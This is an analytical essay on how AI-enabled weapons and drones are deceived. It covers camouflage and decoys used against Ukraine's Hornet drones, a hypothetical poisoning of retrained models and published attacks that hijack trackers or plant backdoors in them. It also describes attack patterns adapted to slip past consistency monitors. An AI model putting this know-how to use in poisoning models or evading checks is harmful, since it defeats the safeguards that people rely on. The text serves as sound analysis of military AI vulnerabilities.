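Retraining a model on battlefield images, the danger Singh raised, could let an enemy influence the model without access to its developers. In a hypothetical case, an army paints a white square on its dummy launchers and lets the other side discover that they are dummies. Analysts correctly label the pictures "decoy", and the next model learns that a white square means a decoy. The army then paints white squares on its real launchers so that the model will classify them as decoys too.

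This plan remains conjecture and could fail. The army would have to guess how many of its pictures had entered the training set and when the new model had gone into service. The model might also have learned to recognise the dummies by their shape and ignored the square. Software that labels its own training images creates a simpler risk, because a launcher once mistaken for a truck can go into the next training set as a truck. Careful human checkers could catch that mistake, but they would find nothing wrong with the pictures of the white squares, which are all labelled correctly.

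## What camouflage and dummies have done to AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The example of white squares on dummy launchers is invented, but photographs and satellite images show that Russian forces in Ukraine have laid tyres on bombers, painted trucks in stripes and posed mannequins as gun crews beside roads. Outsiders have mostly inferred the reasons, and the published reports contain many opinions on whether these tactics worked but almost no measurements.

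### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft, and DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle. Russia has not explained them, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*

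Some observers thought the tyres might shield the aircraft from drones. Others pointed to cruise missiles that Ukraine was then acquiring, which find their target at the end of the flight by comparing an infrared image with stored ones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion on AI that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated this as confirmation of an explanation the outlet had proposed a year earlier.

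Her remark supports a weaker claim. In the quoted passages, she doesn't mention Russia or any specific weapon, or give test results. She was arguing that military users should be able to label new pictures and retrain models themselves, because six months of work would be wasted if the enemy replaced the tyres with something else the next day. A missile can also compare an image with stored ones without using a trained model, so tyres that fooled such a missile would not necessarily have fooled AI.

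The tyres therefore give modest support to the view that AI makes weapons easier to deceive. A person can still recognise a bomber with tyres on it, and a well-placed official said that many models can't. But she did not say how many models fail or how often, and her remarks don't show that a missile missed because of tyres. Russian forces also painted silhouettes of bombers on the concrete at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. This much older kind of deception could also fool a hurried human analyst.

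### What the Hornet does on its own

The two later cases mainly concern the Hornet, a small American-made attack drone that costs about $6,000. Ukraine uses it to hunt supply vehicles far behind the front, as part of what it calls its "middle strike" campaign. Its defence ministry says AI helps the campaign's drones navigate without reliable GPS and identify targets in the last phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

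The Azov corps, which flies modified Hornet drones, has a policy that the operator alone decides to strike, although headlines such as Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* suggest that the drone needs no operator. An officer of the corps said in an interview that the AI can recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved, but that the policy exists because the corps doesn't want to rely too much on AI (The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human".

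According to Shumlianskyi's *American Hornet* (2026), the software shows the operator what types of target it has detected, the operator picks one, and the drone can then dive on it automatically. This account draws on press reports and Russian examinations of wreckage because the maker, Perennial Autonomy, does not disclose even general specifications. A video that Azov published in April shows a red square around a truck, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, but the square doesn't indicate whether the operator or the software chose the target.

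These accounts are compatible if the officer describes what the drone can do and Brave1 describes what Ukrainian units let it do. A unit could change its policy without any visible change to the drone. The policy determines whether a Russian truck's disguise has to fool the operator as well as the drone.

### Striped trucks

Photographs of striped Russian military trucks appeared in late May 2026. Some trucks had roughly straight black-and-white bands and others had a swirling, leaf-like pattern, and both designs covered even the wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" paint of the First World War, which was meant to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge through a periscope.

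Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that dark green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious cues for a model looking for Russian vehicles, and that stripes missing from its training data would "certainly" affect it. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said such paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they differ from the examples the model learned from. Developers can't simply make the model more tolerant of unfamiliar paint, because it might then attack the wrong vehicles, and Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilians also use. De Cubber gave the example of a model trained to detect military buses, which nobody would want to detect school buses as well.

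This explanation is plausible, but neither expert cited a test on the Hornet's model, and there were sceptics on both sides of the war. A Russian blogger who reported the paint thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*. Ukrainian analysts cited by UNIAN said that dazzle paint had worked on large, distant ships against optical rangefinders, but made practically no sense against machine vision. The naval history doesn't settle the matter, because the ships' paint disguised speed and direction, whereas the trucks' paint would have to disguise what the vehicle is.

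A stronger objection is that the stripes, like other painted patterns, may hardly show in infrared. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if thermal imaging were the main means of detection. Reports differ on how common thermal cameras are on the Hornet.

The trade publication Defence Express, quoted in Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), expected the paint to have at most a small psychological effect on an operator who already had the truck in view. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* suggested that the paint was more likely meant for the search phase, when software may be scanning without an operator watching. It also noted that the stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to people.

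Whether the paint helps therefore depends on how the operator and the software share the search. If the software flags a share m of the trucks that a drone passes, and the operator notices a share h of those it misses, the share spotted is

m + (1 − m) × h

The figures below are invented. They assume that stripes halve the software's detections but double the operator's chance of noticing a truck unaided.

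| | Plain truck | Striped truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software flags the truck | 80% | 40% |
| Operator watching one drone notices a truck the software missed | 30% | 60% |
| **Spotted, one drone per operator** | **86%** | **76%** |
| Operator watching several drones notices a truck the software missed | 5% | 10% |
| **Spotted, several drones per operator** | **81%** | **46%** |

The paint barely helps when each operator has one drone, but it cuts the share of trucks spotted by almost half when each has several, even though the software is no worse. The Azov officer named launching several drones at once as one of the advantages of AI, so paint that achieves little now could achieve more as operators rely more on prompts.

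Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the paint, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling design might already be such a change. That seems doubtful, since The War Zone had reported both designs together three days earlier, and different units may have painted them. Brave1's spokesman said that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but would not give specifics. But Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on the stripes might flag a civilian vehicle with a similar-looking logo.

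The striped trucks support both views, but on different points. If the experts are right about the stripes' purpose, someone in the Russian army believes that software has a weakness human observers lack, and was willing to make trucks easier for people to see in order to exploit it. This doesn't show that the stripes work. The method also fits the prediction by Gilmer and colleagues that attackers will choose simple means, since nothing in the reports indicates that anyone calculated the patterns. Such a calculation can't be ruled out, though, because Russia has collected the remains of many Hornets and may have learned something about their software.

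### Mannequin gun crews

In November 2026 the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a 12-second video of what appeared to be fake Russian firing positions beside roads in occupied territory. Photographs showed pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins next to mock machine guns, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The decoys imitate the mobile gun crews that Russia had posted along its supply routes to shoot down drones.

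The channel guessed that the dummies were meant for drones that recognise targets by themselves, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. UNN also thought this likely, but said there was no reliable data on whether the tactic worked. UNN's description of a new Hornet-2 that finds targets independently came from Russian military bloggers.

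Such a dummy might attract a Hornet. Shumlianskyi reported cases in which the drone switched targets and attacked infantry, and inferred that mobile gun crews might be on its list of priority targets. But an operator could have made the switch instead. Geekweek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* mentions other possible purposes for the dummies, such as making Ukrainian reconnaissance overestimate the number of troops on a stretch of road.

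Russian troops had also used mannequins before, against drones flown by people. In October 2024 UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, relaying The Telegraph, described a row of them in a wood, one apparently holding a rocket launcher. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House said the mannequins could make drone operators doubt whether they were attacking the right target. Ukraine had also put out mannequins in the Kharkiv region.

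Of the three cases, the mannequins most clearly support the view that ordinary deception matters more than attacks designed for AI. Russia appears to have used much the same trick against both human pilots and software, without needing to know how the software worked. But this is evidence only about the choice of method, because the effect of the dummies is unknown in both periods.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

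To tell whether stripes protect trucks, an analyst would need to know how often drones attacked striped and plain ones on comparable trips. The monitoring group Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to Lrytas, but that count doesn't include how many trucks got through unharmed or how many of those had stripes. *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) notes that the number of Hornets delivered is also unknown. Comparing losses before and after the paint appeared would not help much either, because Ukraine's mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and May.

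If drones hit plain trucks on 4 percent of trips and striped trucks on 3 percent, an analyst would need records of about 5,300 trips by each kind of truck to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Drivers would also have to choose at random which trucks to paint. They probably paint the ones that use the most dangerous roads, which would make the stripes look less useful than they are.

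A drone missing a striped truck is weak evidence that the stripes fooled it, because drones miss for many reasons. In 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time. The official said jamming was the main problem. Hornet drones have missed during automatic dives because the software failed to account for small obstacles. And if the software never flags a truck, the operator may not know the truck was there.

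Those who do have records have reasons to present them selectively. Azov publishes its hits, and Russian channels publish wreckage from failed attacks. In June the Azov officer mentioned nets and people with shotguns, but not paint, and said Russia had no effective countermeasure yet. He may well have been right, but if he had known that the stripes worked, he probably would not have told a reporter.

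Even full records might not settle the question. The British Admiralty knew which of its ships had dazzle paint and how often they sailed, but its 1918 analysis, as reported in Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026), still produced mixed results.

| | Dazzle-painted ships | Unpainted ships |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sailings on which a ship came under attack | 1.47% | 1.12% |
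| Torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Torpedoed ships struck amidships | 41% | 52% |

Submarines attacked painted ships more often but seem to have aimed at them less accurately. If torpedoes hit both groups equally often per attack, the two effects almost cancel. The relative risk of sinking would then be 1.47 × 0.43 ≈ 0.63 for painted ships and 1.12 × 0.54 ≈ 0.60 for unpainted ones.

Laboratory tests avoid these problems, but their conditions differ from those of the war. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) measured how well a printable patch on the hull disguised an uncrewed boat from camera-based detectors. A patch designed with full knowledge of the model made a small detector miss 6 of 33 boats and a larger one miss 8 of 35, but it never produced a harmless label. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. These rates can't be applied to the Hornet,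 because the stripes cover a whole truck and, as far as is known, nobody calculated them to fool a model. But the tests show that a detector can still find most targets when the pattern was designed with full knowledge of it.

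## Tracking: making the system follow the wrong thing

A drone's software can follow a truck without recognising it in every frame, because tracking bridges short gaps with predictions. People who doubt that adversarial patches are dangerous expect this to defeat most deceptions, since a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next. Others expect tracking to prolong a deception, because a tracker's past output determines where it searches next. Once it starts following the wrong thing, it may keep searching in the wrong place.

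### The tracking cycle

In every frame, a typical tracker predicts the target's position from its last estimated position and speed, then searches a region around that point. Radar engineers call this region a gate. The tracker ignores everything outside the gate and moves its estimate part of the way towards the nearest plausible detection inside. After enough frames without a plausible detection, it drops the track.

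Suppose the launcher drives along a straight road at 10 metres per second and the software checks its position once a second. The search region extends 15 metres either side of the predicted position. After each detection, the tracker corrects its predicted position by half the error and changes its speed estimate by the same number of metres per second. The tracker correctly estimates at the start that the launcher is 100 metres along the road and moving at 10 metres per second. At each of the next two checks, an attacker hides the launcher from the detector and supplies a false detection 12 metres beyond the predicted position.

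| Second | Real position | Predicted position | Detection | Corrected position | Corrected speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 m | 110 m | False, at 122 m | 116 m | 16 m/s |
| 2 | 120 m | 132 m | False, at 144 m | 138 m | 22 m/s |
| 3 | 130 m | 160 m | Real, at 130 m | No match | No change |

If the attacker had stopped after one false detection, the launcher would have been 12 metres from the next prediction, still inside the search region, and the tracker would have recovered. After two, the launcher is 30 metres from the prediction and outside the search region, so the tracker ignores a correct detection of it and continues along an empty stretch of road until it drops the track.

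The attacker had to hide the real launcher as well as create a false one. If the detector had reported both in the first frame, the tracker would have chosen the real launcher because it was exactly at the predicted position. Smaller corrections would also make this tracker harder to mislead, but slower to follow a launcher that actually sped up.

A jammer can draw a radar's gate away in a similar way. It first sends back a copy of the radar's pulse that arrives with the target's real echo but is stronger, so the radar centres its gate on the copy. It then delays each copy a little more than the last. As an invented example, if the gate extends 75 metres either side of its centre and each copy appears 30 metres farther out, the real echo is outside the gate after three steps. When the jammer switches off, the gate is empty and the radar has to search again. A radar can check whether the apparent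 movement matches the speed it measures from the echo's frequency, so the jammer has to imitate both the movement and the frequency shift. Neither the jammer nor the radar needs machine learning for any of this.

### One correct frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues at RAND used tracking as an argument against patches. If a patch defeated the detector in 99 percent of frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds, which they considered enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to build an accurate track. A vehicle at 15 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time. Linking detections 50 metres apart is fairly easy on an empty desert road but much harder in traffic.

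A common tracker for self-driving cars would not manage it. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe a recommended setting that starts a track after six detections in a row and drops it after 60 misses, or two seconds. If one frame in a hundred is correct at random, the chance of 60 misses in a row is

0.99^60 ≈ 0.55

so the tracker would drop an existing track more often than not before the next correct detection. It would almost never start a new one. A tracker with a longer memory could bridge the gaps, but it would also keep false tracks alive for longer.

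RAND's calculation also assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. A note in the report acknowledges this assumption, which is probably wrong. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) thinned out the frames of drone video prepared for an attack on trackers because neighbouring ones were nearly identical. A patch that works in one such frame will probably work in the next. Over 100 seconds of video, a 99 percent success rate leaves 30 correct frames. These could be spread out, one every 3.3 seconds, or all fall within a single second, leaving the vehicle unseen for the other 99. At 15 metres per second, it would travel almost 1.5 kilometres in that time.

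Clustered failures can also help the defender. In RAND's desert test, the patches had some effect on the detectors up to about 100 feet and none above that, so a drone that climbed higher would have got a long run of correct frames, and six in a row would be enough to restart the track. RAND's conclusion may therefore still be right for a drone that keeps changing its view, but the 3.3-second figure doesn't establish it.

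The same assumption makes another widely repeated figure look too reassuring. Jia and colleagues reasoned that an attack on the detector must succeed in 60 consecutive frames to erase a tracked object, which they translated into a success rate of over 98 percent. No attack had come close. If frames were independent, even a 98.3 percent rate would produce 60 successes in a row only about 36 percent of the time. But a patch that works from a particular angle may keep working for as long as the camera holds that angle, so an attack with a much lower average success rate could still erase the track. Ma (2025) also treats the need for consistency across frames as a major obstacle to attacks on detection alone. The average success rate doesn't show how large that obstacle is, because it doesn't measure how many frames in a row the detector misses the object.

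### False speeds and projected light

Jia and colleagues avoided the 60-frame requirement by attacking the track itself. A patch on the back of a car erases the car's true box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. This gives the track a false sideways speed, so when the true box returns, the tracker may no longer match it to the track. On 20 clips of civilian driving video, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25 percent of the time.

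One frame was enough 50 percent of the time at one tracker setting and 30 percent at another. The setting that gave new detections more weight was harder to attack, which is the opposite of what the launcher example suggests.

The false track lasted only two seconds, and the real car was missing for about 0.2 seconds, until the software had detected it often enough to start a new track. That might be long enough to cause a road accident. In a weapons chain, the new track could matter more than the gap, because an identification or approval attached to the old track number might not carry over. The researchers hand-picked the clips from a set of 100 and altered the stored frames, so the results don't show that a printed patch could place a false box so precisely.

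Many newer trackers don't rely on estimated speed. A Siamese tracker stores a picture of the target, compares it with a search area in each new frame and makes a heat map of the most likely matches. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, which projects faint patterns onto surfaces around the target to move the tracker's box in a chosen direction. It succeeded 92 percent of the time overall and 81 to 89 percent in real-world tests, taking 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. Smoothing the track with predicted motion did not stop it.

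These were trackers for self-driving cars and security cameras. The attacker needed a good approximation of the camera's view, and 63 to 82 percent of the surroundings had to be usable as a projection surface. Xie and colleagues add that projectors depend on the lighting and need a flat surface nearby, which rules out most vehicles crossing open country in daylight as targets.

The 2022 paper *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* describes an attack that plants a weakness in the tracker during training. When a printed trigger was on a person or an iPad, the poisoned tracker drew boxes much smaller than the object, and in the iPad video it followed the wrong thing. Two videos are limited evidence, but a box that is too small is a serious problem for a drone that uses the box's size to judge distance.

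### The umbrella that pulls a drone closer

A consumer drone that follows a person usually tries to keep the tracker's box the same size. When the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone flies forward until it returns to its original size. The FlyTrap attack uses an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone's software treats the smaller box as a person who has moved away, so the drone comes closer. It stops at a distance

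d = λ × r × d₀

where d₀ is the starting distance, λ is the umbrella's size relative to the person and r is the share of the umbrella's width that the box covers. If the umbrella is 0.7 times the person's height and the box covers half of it, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 4.2 metres.

Xie and colleagues also made a progressive version that reveals finer detail as the drone comes closer, which shrinks the box again. Tracking over time makes the deception worse, because each error moves the drone to where the next error is larger. The tracker also bases the size of its next search area on its last box, so a small box leaves less of the real scene to search.

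The team first tested the attack on a drone it had built, with full knowledge of each of the four trackers used. The tests started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Both progressive patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time, close enough to hit it with the umbrella, while the ordinary patterns never did. All the patterns also brought it within nine metres, the range of a net gun, every time, but some trials had started inside that range.

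This 100 percent closed-loop success rate comes from seven trials per pattern. For safety, instead of flying the drone, an experimenter carried it forward by hand until the box regained its original size. This is a reasonable way to test the tracker and the distance calculation, but it leaves out wind, vibration and the drone's own flight control.

The tests on three commercial drones did involve real flights, ten for each drone, and the attacker did not know how their trackers worked.

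| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started inside | Started inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started inside | Started inside | 80% |

A 60 percent result from ten flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The effect was still real, since a plain black umbrella produced no reaction in ten repeated tests, and the controller screen of the DJI Mini 4 Pro showed the tracking box shrinking onto the attacker's umbrella as the drone descended towards them.

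Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It had an ordinary pattern rather than a progressive one, and it looks rather like a standing person. When patterns made for one research tracker were tested on another, the ordinary ones succeeded 13 percent of the time on average and the progressive ones only 4 percent. Although the progressive patterns pulled a known drone closest, they were therefore less likely to work on an unknown one.

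Because the calculated patterns contained a human-like shape, a simple photograph of a person might have worked as well. On recorded video, the team compared its patterns with a photograph of the tracked person printed on the umbrella, averaging success rates under strict and lenient definitions. The photograph scored 36 percent, the ordinary calculated pattern 34 percent and the progressive pattern 54 percent. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph fell to 13 percent and the progressive pattern to 34 percent. Calculation therefore helped most when the attacker couldn't prepare for a particular scene. The tests on commercial drones didn't include a printed photograph, so they don't show whether one would have worked as well there.

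### Passing the consistency checks

Tracking should make deception easier to notice, because software can check whether a target's shape and movement make sense over time. Xie and colleagues tested FlyTrap against three such checks, all developed for self-driving cars. One, PercepGuard, examines whether the tracker's box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. Another, VOGUES, compares the box with a separate detector and with the person's pose. They then adapted FlyTrap's patterns to satisfy each check.

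| How often the check raised an alarm | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 1% | 4% |
| Plain umbrella | Not reported | 66% |
| FlyTrap, not adapted | 61% | 89% |
| FlyTrap, adapted | 3% | 52% |

The adapted attack almost entirely evaded PercepGuard. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so more often for a plain umbrella, so an operator would have trouble using it to identify an attack. The third check, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the drone's own movement. In a simulator, it never detected the attack at any setting the team tried, although they used only one attack sequence.

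Adapting the pattern lowered the attack's success rate on recorded video by less than 10 percentage points. But the attacker knew both the tracker and the check, and the team did not test the adapted patterns on the commercial drones. No experiment has yet shown an umbrella pattern that works against an unfamiliar drone and also evades its checks.

### Switching to another target

Some attacks make a drone follow someone else rather than pulling it closer. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, a 2025 paper, describes how one person can take over another's identity in the tracker through movement alone. The military equivalent could be as simple as a launcher and a truck entering a wood together and leaving by different roads, since a tracker that relies on position may then give the launcher's number to the truck. Published success rates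 for identity attacks can mislead because the usual measure counts any change of identity, even if the old number doesn't pass to another object.

Some newer trackers carry a learned summary of each object from frame to frame, in a fixed number of slots. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked five of them, either by filling the slots with false tracks or by corrupting the summaries of real ones. Identity switches rose more than tenfold in the worst cases, and a standard tracking score fell by up to about 30 points. The paper argues that the trackers' memory makes attacks last longer. This is the clearest support for the idea that tracking makes deception persist, but the physical versions of the attack were simulated. Removing the memory would also be risky. Zhang and colleagues recount that Uber's software discarded an object's track history whenever its classification changed, so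 it could not anticipate a fatal collision with a pedestrian.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a drone's camera mount. Drones stabilise their cameras using motion sensors that certain sounds can disturb. The false readings make the camera drift, so the target appears to jump and the tracker may start following a similar person nearby. In simulation, the tracker switched targets in 75 percent of trials and lost its target in another 19 percent. In tests on a commercial drone, the attack had an overall success rate of 95.5 percent.

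Those tests depended on favourable conditions. The attacker had studied an identical camera mount, and a second object of the same kind was close to the target with nothing else nearby. The most reliable version also requires a device attached to the drone. Someone posing as a maintenance technician might be able to attach one, but a truck driver under attack could not. Li and colleagues suggest sound beams or lasers as remote alternatives.

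### From consumer drones to weapons

None of these experiments involved a weapon. The results would carry over only if the weapon followed its target by appearance, as Ukraine's target-lock drones seem to do, and the pattern worked on a tracker the attacker had probably never tested. FlyTrap showed that this is possible by succeeding against three commercial products, but only one of its several umbrellas worked, so an attacker can't count on it.

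The deception would also have to produce a useful result. Pulling an attack drone closer achieves nothing, because it is already trying to reach its target, and a tracking box that shrinks onto part of a truck still leads the drone to the truck. The drones most exposed to FlyTrap are those that watch from a fixed distance, which an enemy could draw into range of a net and capture intact. To protect a vehicle from an attack drone, the deception would have to move the box off the vehicle or onto another object, as AttrackZone and Banshee do.

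Distance also limits the attack. Xie and colleagues designed FlyTrap for tracking within 20 metres, the usual limit for the consumer drones they studied, and found that some umbrellas might work at 30 or 40 metres. Bondar put the automated part of a Ukrainian drone's flight at 100 to 1,000 metres. With the same lens, an umbrella looks fifty times smaller at 1,000 metres than at 20, but Xie and colleagues note that some police drones with zoom cameras can track a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away. The umbrella also has to point towards the drone. In simulation, it still worked when it was about 10 degrees off but lost much of its effect at 30 degrees, so soldiers would have to know where the drone was.

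An approaching drone's camera will eventually be close enough to resolve the pattern, but little time may remain to divert it. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 40 metres in 1.3 seconds. AttrackZone took up to about three seconds on average to move a box, and a drone that starts to turn so late may still hit the vehicle or explode close enough to damage it.

An operator could undo much of the harm by marking the target again, so Xie and colleagues regarded merely breaking a track as a temporary success. But the operator needs a working video link and must notice that the tracking box has moved. An attacker could therefore combine a deceptive pattern with jamming to cut the link.

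## Engagement: from a false target to a fired weapon

Engagement is the last chance to catch a deception. If a tracker has switched by mistake from a launcher to a farm truck, nobody is harmed until a person or a program sends a weapon after the truck. People who think AI makes weapons easier to deceive expect most deceptions to get through, because the engagement software works largely from labels and coordinates received from earlier stages. Sceptics expect a second sensor, a pilot's camera or a staff officer to catch them. Both can be right about the same attack, because a deception caught late may already have used up a missile or the minutes needed to fire one.

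### Ranking targets and assigning weapons

Ranking software gives each target a value, and an assignment program then decides which weapon goes to which target. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which gives the second job to a large language model, describes it as allocating interceptors to incoming threats within limits of time, geometry and operations. In a simple textbook version, the program minimises the value it expects to survive:

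sum over all targets i of V(i) × (1 − p)^n(i)

V(i) is the value of target i, p is the chance that one weapon destroys it, and n(i) is the number of weapons sent. The value depends heavily on the label, so any mistake the classifier makes carries over into the program.

In an invented example, an air force has two missiles, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. It faces a launcher worth 10, a command vehicle worth 6 and a truck worth 2. The best plan sends one missile at the launcher and one at the command vehicle, which leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 + 2 = 5.2. The enemy then adds a dummy that the classifier labels a launcher. The program sends one missile at each "launcher", and the expected surviving value, not counting the dummy, rises to 10 × 0.2 + 6 + 2 = 10. The dummy protects the command vehicle, the next most valuable target, but leaves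 the real launcher in as much danger as before.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment* (2025) trains the ranking software as well, for a game in which a turret defends itself against monsters. A simple rule ranks monsters by distance, so a player who knew the rule could send a harmless one in first. The trained version weighs several factors, which makes it harder for both its owner and an opponent to predict.

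An enemy who can't get into the network can still change what such software observes. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), which concerns drone navigation, distinguishes attacks on a trained system's observations from attacks on its actions, its model and the rewards it learns from. According to the paper, most defences prepare a system for known disturbances and often do worse against new ones.

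Movement can also deceive the ranking. A missile might fly towards one ship, then turn towards another after the defenders have committed their interceptors. *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies via Outlier-Robust Filtering* (2025) simulates an observer trying to infer the real target from an incomplete track. Its method gives less weight to measurements that don't fit, and it detected deceptive switches with less computation than earlier methods. Public tests of attacks on working military ranking systems are hard to find, so the evidence for such attacks comes mainly from games and simulations.

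### Saturation by decoys

Decoys can also defeat an assignment program by giving it more targets than it has weapons. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones alongside its armed Shahed drones, which it calls Gerans. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar echo until it resembles that of an armed drone. Like the American MALD, they work whether a person or a model classifies the radar echo.

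Estimates of the decoys' share vary. War on the Rocks cites media reports of 50 percent. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) puts the share at about 40 percent in the last quarter of 2025, with a higher share in large attacks and about 20 percent in some small ones. For 2026, Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports an analyst's estimate of 30 to 40 percent of launches in May, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives 35 to 40 percent for large attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security's older *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* implied a share of up to two-thirds but called the figure extremely uncertain.

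The following illustration uses invented numbers. The defenders have 40 interceptors, each of which hits 90 percent of the time, and send no more than one at any drone. Russia first launches 50 armed drones:

- 40 × 0.9 = 36 shot down
- 50 − 36 = 14 get through

Russia then adds 50 decoys that nobody can tell apart from the armed drones. Half of the interceptors now go to decoys:

- 20 × 0.9 = 18 armed drones shot down
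- 50 − 18 = 32 get through

Finally, the defenders get a classifier that correctly labels 80 percent of each kind. It labels 40 armed drones and 10 decoys as armed, which makes 50 possible targets. The 40 interceptors cover four-fifths of them, so 32 go to armed drones and 8 to decoys:

- 32 × 0.9 = 28.8 armed drones shot down
- 50 − 28.8 = 21.2, so about 21 get through

The classifier removes more than half of the decoys' effect, which gives Russia a reason to attack the classifier. If improved decoys passed as armed half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the classifier would label 65 drones as armed, and about 28 armed drones would get through.

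It also changes whether decoys are worth buying. With every interceptor already in use, Russia could get 18 more armed drones through simply by launching 18 more. At UNIAN's figure of at least $50,000 for a Shahed, that would cost $900,000 or more, whereas 50 decoys at under $10,000 each cost less than $500,000. Against the classifier, the same decoys get only about seven more armed drones through, which Russia could achieve with about $360,000 worth of Shaheds. A decoy is therefore worth up to $18,000 when nobody can identify it, but only about $7,200 when the classifier is at work. The published price of "under $10,000" could fall on either side of the lower figure. (This leaves out limits on how many Shaheds the factory can build, and the video reconnaissance that some decoys carry out.)

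Russia can also exploit a classifier by arming the decoys. Ukraine's military intelligence says the Gerbera-2, an enlarged Gerbera, carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. If ten of the 50 decoys in the illustration were armed and the classifier still treated them as ordinary Gerberas, eight or nine of them would get through as well. Defenders who can't rule out a warhead may have to shoot at everything again.

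Ukraine already shoots at many decoys. UNIAN reports that Russia launched 8,150 long-range drones in May 2026 and that Ukraine shot down 7,476, so 674 escaped. If 30 percent of the drones launched were decoys, there were about 2,445 decoys, and Ukraine must have brought down at least 1,770 of them even if all 674 that escaped were decoys. The count of drones shot down may include some lost to jamming, but it is still good evidence that decoys use up the defenders' effort.

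It is less clear that decoys help the armed drones get through. Anokhin found that the share of armed drones hitting their targets was generally lowest in the largest attacks, although saturation should raise it. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, 300 of them armed, and there were 60 hits. On 26–27 December, it launched 519, again 300 of them armed, and there were 25 hits. By contrast, 70 to 80 percent of the armed drones hit their targets in some attacks with 100 to 200 drones.

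Distance probably explains part of this. Large attacks often go deep into Ukraine, while defenders have less time to respond when targets are near the front or the border. Anokhin also thinks that large attacks use drones mainly to exhaust air defences so that more expensive missiles get through, an effect that a count of drone hits wouldn't measure. The record therefore neither refutes nor confirms the arithmetic.

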